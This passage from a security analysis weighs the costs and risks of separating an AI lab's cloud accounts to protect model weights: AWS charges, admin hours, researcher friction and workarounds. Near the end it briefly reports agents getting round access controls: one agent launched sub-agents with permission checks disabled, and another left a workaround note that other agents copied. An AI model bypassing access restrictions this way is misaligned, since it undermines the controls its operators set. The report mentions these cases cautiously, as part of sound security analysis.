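A research account costs more because it needs a network and usually a cluster, which AWS charges for by the hour. The table shows the monthly cost of one such account in one region, assuming 730 hours a month. It uses AWS's list prices, from pages such as *Amazon VPC* and *Amazon GuardDuty*, but the usage amounts are assumptions.

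| Item | List price | Assumed use | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private endpoints, which connect machines to AWS services without the internet | $0.01 an hour in each zone | 10 endpoints in 2 zones | $146.00 |
| Kubernetes cluster | $0.10 an hour | 1 | $73.00 |
| Gateways for outbound internet traffic | $0.05 an hour, with a public address | 1 in each of 2 zones | $73.00 |
| Connection to the lab's central network | $0.05 an hour | 1 | $36.50 |
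| Audit log | $2 per 100,000 events | 1 million events | $20.00 |
| Threat detection | $4 per million events, $1 per gigabyte of network logs | 1 million events, 10 gigabytes | $14.00 |
| Configuration recording | $0.003 per change, $0.001 per rule check | 1,000 changes, 2,000 checks | $5.00 |
| Total | | | $367.50 |

The first four items cost $328.50 a month even if the account is idle. For example, AWS bills for a private endpoint until the customer deletes it. The cost of the other three depends on activity, so a lab that spreads the same jobs over more accounts pays about the same for them in total.

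Recording every change to cloud resources can be expensive when jobs are short. In an example from AWS, a customer creates and deletes 200 temporary resources ten times a day, and recording the changes costs $372 a month for each account and region. The lab can reduce this by recording each resource once a day, which in an AWS example cuts the cost of 1,000 changes from $3.00 to $1.20. But a daily record can miss a permission that a thief adds and removes within hours, so the accounts that hold weights should keep recording every change.

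| Accounts | Each with its own network and cluster | One shared network, separate clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,675 | $1,376 |
| 50 | $18,375 | $5,856 |
| 500 | $183,750 | $56,256 |

In the cheaper arrangement, one central account pays for the endpoints, the gateways and the network connection, and the other accounts use them. AWS describes how FactSet, a financial data company, attaches new accounts to a network that a central team manages. But a shared network makes it easier for an intruder in one account to reach machines in the others. The example lab could give its frontier accounts their own network for another $255.50 a month.

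Duplicating shared services costs more than separating accounts. If each of the five services needs machines worth $500 a month (an invented figure), a second set for the frontier group costs $2,500 a month, and a set for each of 90 open training runs costs $225,000 a month. The machines may also be hard to get. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) notes that customers report trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand.

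### Compared with idle accelerators

A reserved machine with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators costs $112.32 an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. That is about $82,000 a month. The bill for 10 accounts would pay for 33 hours on one machine, and the bill for 500 accounts would pay for a little over two machines for the whole month.

If a lab splits its accelerators as well as its accounts, the idle machines cost far more than the accounts. For the earlier example of 100 busy machines, the next table shows how many spare machines each split needs beyond the 10 for a single pool. It assumes each model's accounts share one pool, except in the last row, where each run has its own.

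| Split | Accounts | Account charges per month | Extra spare machines | Their cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier or other model, by environment | 6 | $2,205 | 3.4 | $280,000 |
| Model by environment | 12 | $4,410 | 6.6 | $539,000 |
| Training run | 90 | $33,075 | 84.9 | $7.0 million |

The middle column would be the whole cost if the accounts shared one reservation. For the six-account split, that cost is about 0.03% of the $8.2 million a month spent on the 100 busy machines.

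A frontier lab probably negotiates a price below the public one, but prices have been rising. AWS raised its reservation prices by about 20% in July 2026, the second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The loss from an idle machine also exceeds its price when the lab can't get another. InfoQ reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS's large committed capacity is largely sold out through 2027.

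Data transfer charges can also exceed account charges. AWS charges $0.045 for each gigabyte that passes through an outbound gateway, even when the data goes to AWS's own storage in the same region. If the frontier run sends 13,000 checkpoints of 1 terabyte each this way, the gateway adds $585,000 over the run's 90 days, more than 500 accounts would cost over the same period. AWS offers a free type of endpoint for storage traffic that avoids the charge, but someone has to set it up in every network, so the chance of missing one grows with the number of networks.

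Separate accounts can also save money. Yi points out that in a single account, a company has trouble telling which team spent what unless staff label every resource, so unused machines may go unnoticed for a long time. With one account per team, the bill is already split by team. If this helps the example lab notice one forgotten B300 machine a day earlier each month, it saves about $2,700, more than the charges on all six accounts.

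### The life of an account

Staff have to create each account, apply the lab's standard settings to it, keep its policies and software up to date, check who can access it, and eventually close it. Software can do most of this work, but people still have to make some decisions.

Opening an account by hand means entering personal and billing details and verifying a phone number each time, as Yi describes. A company with an AWS organization can automate this. At FactSet, according to AWS, new accounts go into a group that determines their policies and which internal budget pays for them. FactSet deletes the default network that comes with each account, connects the account to a shared network and generates a unique email address for it. Someone still has to decide which group an account belongs in and who may use it, and if that person puts a frontier account in a group with loose rules, the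 automation will apply those rules to it.

Automation can connect accounts that a company meant to separate. Here, email to every account's address goes to a small team of cloud administrators, which resets a developer account's root password by email on the rare occasions when it needs to sign in as the root user. A thief who could read that mail might be able to do the same for every account, unless a second authentication factor or an organization-wide policy prevented it. A lab that copies this design should count the mailbox as a shared service.

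One mistake in a policy change can affect every account at once. AWS recommends testing policies on a separate group of accounts before applying them widely. It also recommends a group for suspended accounts, where staff can restrict an account's activity before closing it. Both practices add accounts that hold no research.

Clusters need regular upgrades. According to AWS, a new version of Kubernetes comes out about every four months, and AWS gives each one standard support for 14 months. A lab that installs every version upgrades each cluster about three times a year. Vantage's *What is AWS AmazonEKS-Hours:extendedSupport?* (2025) explains that AWS charges $0.60 an hour, six times the standard rate, for a cluster whose version is past standard support. This raises the cluster's cost from $73 to $438 a month.

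The hours in the next table are rough assumptions for an account that has its own cluster and stays open for a year.

| Stage | What people still do when software does the rest | Hours per account |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and standard settings | Choose the owner, the group and the users | 3 |
| Policy updates | Approve exceptions and repair failed updates | 3 |
| Patching | Test and supervise three cluster upgrades | 12 |
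| Audit | Ask owners every quarter who still needs access | 4 |
| Closure | Find out whether anyone still needs the checkpoints | 2 |
| Total | | 24 |

On these figures, 12 accounts take 288 hours a year, about a sixth of one person's time. Fifty take 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of one person's time, and 500 take 12,000 hours, or the work of nearly seven people. Half of the work is cluster upgrades, so a lab can save much of that time by running several accounts' small jobs on one shared cluster, but doing so brings the risks described earlier.

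The audit is the easiest stage to skip because nothing breaks when staff skip it. Earlier, 20 leftover assignments to the frontier model raised the lab's average exposure by 0.13. If adding accounts leaves nobody time for the quarterly audit, the lab could lose more security through leftover assignments than it gained from the new boundaries.

### What companies with many accounts report

The best published evidence that a small team can run a very large number of accounts comes from ProGlove. *6,000 AWS accounts, three people, one platform*, a post that Blank wrote with AWS, explains that the company wanted the account to serve as the boundary between customers. In a shared account, that boundary would have depended on separate permissions and data partitions for each customer. According to sysdesign wiki's 2026 summary of the post, which has the same title, the accounts hold more than 120,000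 copies of the company's services, or about 20 in each.

At 1,800 working hours a year each, three people have 5,400 hours for 6,000 accounts, or 0.9 hours per account, about a twenty-seventh of the 24 hours assumed for the example lab. Most of the difference probably arises because ProGlove's accounts are uniform. ProGlove installs the same services in every account, its customers have no reason to ask for special permissions, and AWS maintains the machines that run its functions. A lab's accounts differ, and researchers change what is in them every day.

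ProGlove's documentation describes updating more than 2,000 copies of its software with an AWS tool that applies one change to many accounts. An update could take about an hour, even with the tool set to work on all the copies in parallel. Occasionally, one or two copies failed with an AWS error, which was enough to ruin an engineer's day.

Errors like these rarely affect any given account, but with thousands of accounts they become common. If one update in ten failed somewhere among 2,000 copies, the failure rate for each copy would be about 1 in 19,000. At that rate, a lab with 12 accounts would have a failure in about one update in 1,600, and a lab with 450 accounts, one for each recent training run, would have a failure in about one in 43. A failed update is usually just a nuisance, but if it was meant to remove a thief's access, the thief still has access to the account it missed.

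ProGlove's staff close accounts by running scripts by hand because, according to sysdesign wiki, full automation would cost more than it saved at the rate customers leave. The example lab would close 30 accounts a month if each large run had its own, so full automation would probably be worth the cost there. Before closing an account, the lab's staff would have to check for checkpoints that other runs still read.

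Pinterest had trouble with far fewer accounts. According to AWS, it had about 20 in early 2022, plus the one that managed them. They were all at one level, with no groups or classifications. The company had moved new projects into separate accounts as it ran into the limits of its existing setup, without an overall plan. It had to assemble a team from several departments to design a new structure.

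ProGlove has 300 times as many accounts as Pinterest had, so the number of accounts alone is a poor guide to how much trouble they cause. A lab that adds accounts one at a time, each with its own exceptions, could end up in Pinterest's position well before it has 50 accounts. Both companies' stories appear on the blogs of AWS, which has an interest in showing that many accounts can work. ProGlove's complaints about its deployments, published on its own site, are probably a better guide to daily operation.

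Complexity also weakens security. Thiergart argues that a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack, and that protecting weights against the most capable states will require labs to simplify their systems radically. Extra accounts fit that advice poorly unless they are nearly identical or replace something more complicated, such as a long list of permissions inside one account.

### Time lost by researchers

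A researcher who trains a model in one account and evaluates it in another has to change roles several times a day. If each of the example lab's 120 researchers switches four times a day and each switch takes a minute, the lab loses eight hours a day, the equivalent of one full-time researcher. The number and length of the switches are assumptions. If people also need four minutes to pick up their train of thought after each switch, the loss is 40 hours a day.

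Access requests add to this. In the earlier example, each of the 40 frontier researchers needs to read the weights directly one day a week, which means 40 requests a week. Suppose each request takes the researcher five minutes to write and two approvers three minutes each to handle, and the researcher then waits two hours and gets useful work done in only half that time.

| Cause | Hours lost per week |
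|---|---|
| Role switches | 40 |
| Writing and approving requests | 7 |
| Waiting for approval | 40 |
| Total | 87 |

The total is 1.8% of the lab's 4,800 working hours a week. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, that time costs about $75,000 a month, or 17 times the provider's charges for 12 accounts.

An average of 1.8% is modest, but most of it falls on the frontier researchers, whom the lab would least like to slow down. Each of them spends more than an hour a week on requests and waiting, in addition to the time spent switching.

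The loss is much larger when machines sit idle as well as people. If a 40-machine job fails because its role can't read a dataset, and the lab has nothing else to run on those machines, a two-hour wait costs about $9,000. If the job fails on a Friday evening and nobody approves the permission change until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the wait costs about $270,000. Under that pressure, an on-call engineer will be tempted to attach a policy that allows everything and tidy it up later.

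### How people respond to burdensome security

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort a rule demanded against its benefit to them and to the company. The researchers conclude that people will tolerate only a limited amount of such effort, and that companies should manage this tolerance the way they manage money. A demanding rule leaves less tolerance for the others.

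In the example lab, the 40 hours a week that researchers spend switching roles also leave them with less patience for things that matter more, such as reading an approval request carefully before accepting it. Separating the lab's three small models from one another uses some of that patience to protect 20% of the lab's value.

People who lose patience with security rules may still care about security. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analyzed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found that some security-conscious employees who felt unable to follow the official rules had devised their own substitutes, usually without the security staff knowing. In an AI lab, a team might copy a checkpoint into its sandbox account and restrict the folder to its own members. The team would think it was being careful, but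 the security staff's list of places that hold weights would omit the copy.

Both studies rely on employees' self-reports, and neither looked at cloud accounts or AI labs. Published evidence about AI researchers is thin. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart judged that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs to counter insider threats would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. She co-leads a task force that aims to make the highest level of security available to AI labs, so she has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. But she gave no measurements, and she was talking about restricting what people may know, which is a heavier burden than separate accounts.

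Some of the behavior from earlier sections fits the same pattern. Researchers kept weights on their own laptops, and an Anthropic employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Convenience is a plausible motive for both, but nobody has shown that strict boundaries caused either.

AI agents may change the problem, since they can switch roles repeatedly without getting frustrated. But a blocked agent can also look for another way to get what it needs. The OpenAI agent that couldn't get a file and left a note in the shared package store had found a workaround, which other agents then copied. Researchers who delegate work across several accounts also have a reason to give the agent access to all of them at the start, so that it doesn't stop overnight to ask for it.

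### When friction raises exposure

Workarounds can cancel the benefit of a finer split. In the earlier example, each researcher can open two compartments, and a thief has a 10% chance of taking over a shared service that can access every compartment. Average exposure then falls from 0.19 with 20 compartments to 0.118 with 100.

Now suppose that the extra boundaries slow people down so much that one researcher in five obtains a standing role that opens 50 of the 100 compartments. The average share of compartments that a login opens directly is then

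0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116

and average exposure is

0.9 × 0.116 + 0.1 = 0.204

The lab has five times as many compartments as before and slightly more exposure. Exposure is equal under the two arrangements when one researcher in six has the broad role, which is 20 people in the example lab. If fewer people have it, the finer split still results in less exposure, provided that nobody would have had a broad role under the coarser one.

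A single misplaced copy of a model can do more damage than many broad roles. If the lab has cut read access to the frontier model to 12 people, the model contributes 0.08 to average exposure. If one of them then leaves a copy in a folder that all 120 researchers can open, the contribution rises to 0.80.

The chance of this depends on the number of readers and how much the rules annoy them. If each of the 12 has a 1% chance per year of leaving such a copy, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. If friction raises each reader's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one does rises to 46%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a lab should make legitimate work with the frontier weights as easy as it can for the few people allowed to do it. The lab should also search its other accounts for large files that look like checkpoints. An automated search could find a copy within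 a day, though a thief may find it first.

### Tools that hide the boundaries

The usual reply is that good tools hide account boundaries from researchers. A researcher types one command, and the tool chooses the account, obtains the right role and starts the job. If this cut each switch from a minute to five seconds, the lab would lose about 3 hours a week to switching instead of 40.

The same tool would not shorten the wait for approval. The lab could do that by putting somebody on duty to answer requests within 15 minutes, which would cut the time lost to waiting from 40 hours a week to 5. Together, the two changes would lower the total from 87 hours to about 16. The example lab has only eight such requests a day, so the person on duty could do other work in between and still have time to call the researcher about anything unusual.

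A tool also needs permissions. If it runs on the researcher's laptop and uses only the researcher's own roles, it lets a thief with the researcher's session work faster but gives the thief no additional access. If it runs as a central service with its own access to every account, it becomes another shared service through which an attacker could reach all the weights.

Even then, the tool may be worth having. If a thief who holds a researcher's login has an extra 2% chance of taking over the central tool, average exposure rises from 0.118 to 0.136, assuming 100 compartments with two open to each researcher. That is well below the 0.204 that results if one researcher in five gets a broad role instead. On these assumptions, the tool is worthwhile unless the extra chance of a takeover exceeds about 10%. The laptop version would be better still, as long as it prevents the broad roles equally well.

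Tools that hide account boundaries from researchers can also remove the protection those boundaries provide. In the three-account AWS setup described earlier, a thief with a scientist's stolen session could run a job that reads the data, even though the scientist never opens the account that holds it. A lab should therefore judge such a tool by what a thief could do with it, not by how many accounts it crosses.

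The 80 researchers without frontier access will notice the frontier boundary whatever tools the lab uses, because the lab has to refuse their requests for the frontier weights. It can make a refusal less disruptive by giving it immediately and offering an alternative that may serve the purpose, such as a query service for the frontier model or the weights of a smaller one. A researcher who gets a usable alternative within a minute has less reason to ask a friend on the frontier team for a copy.
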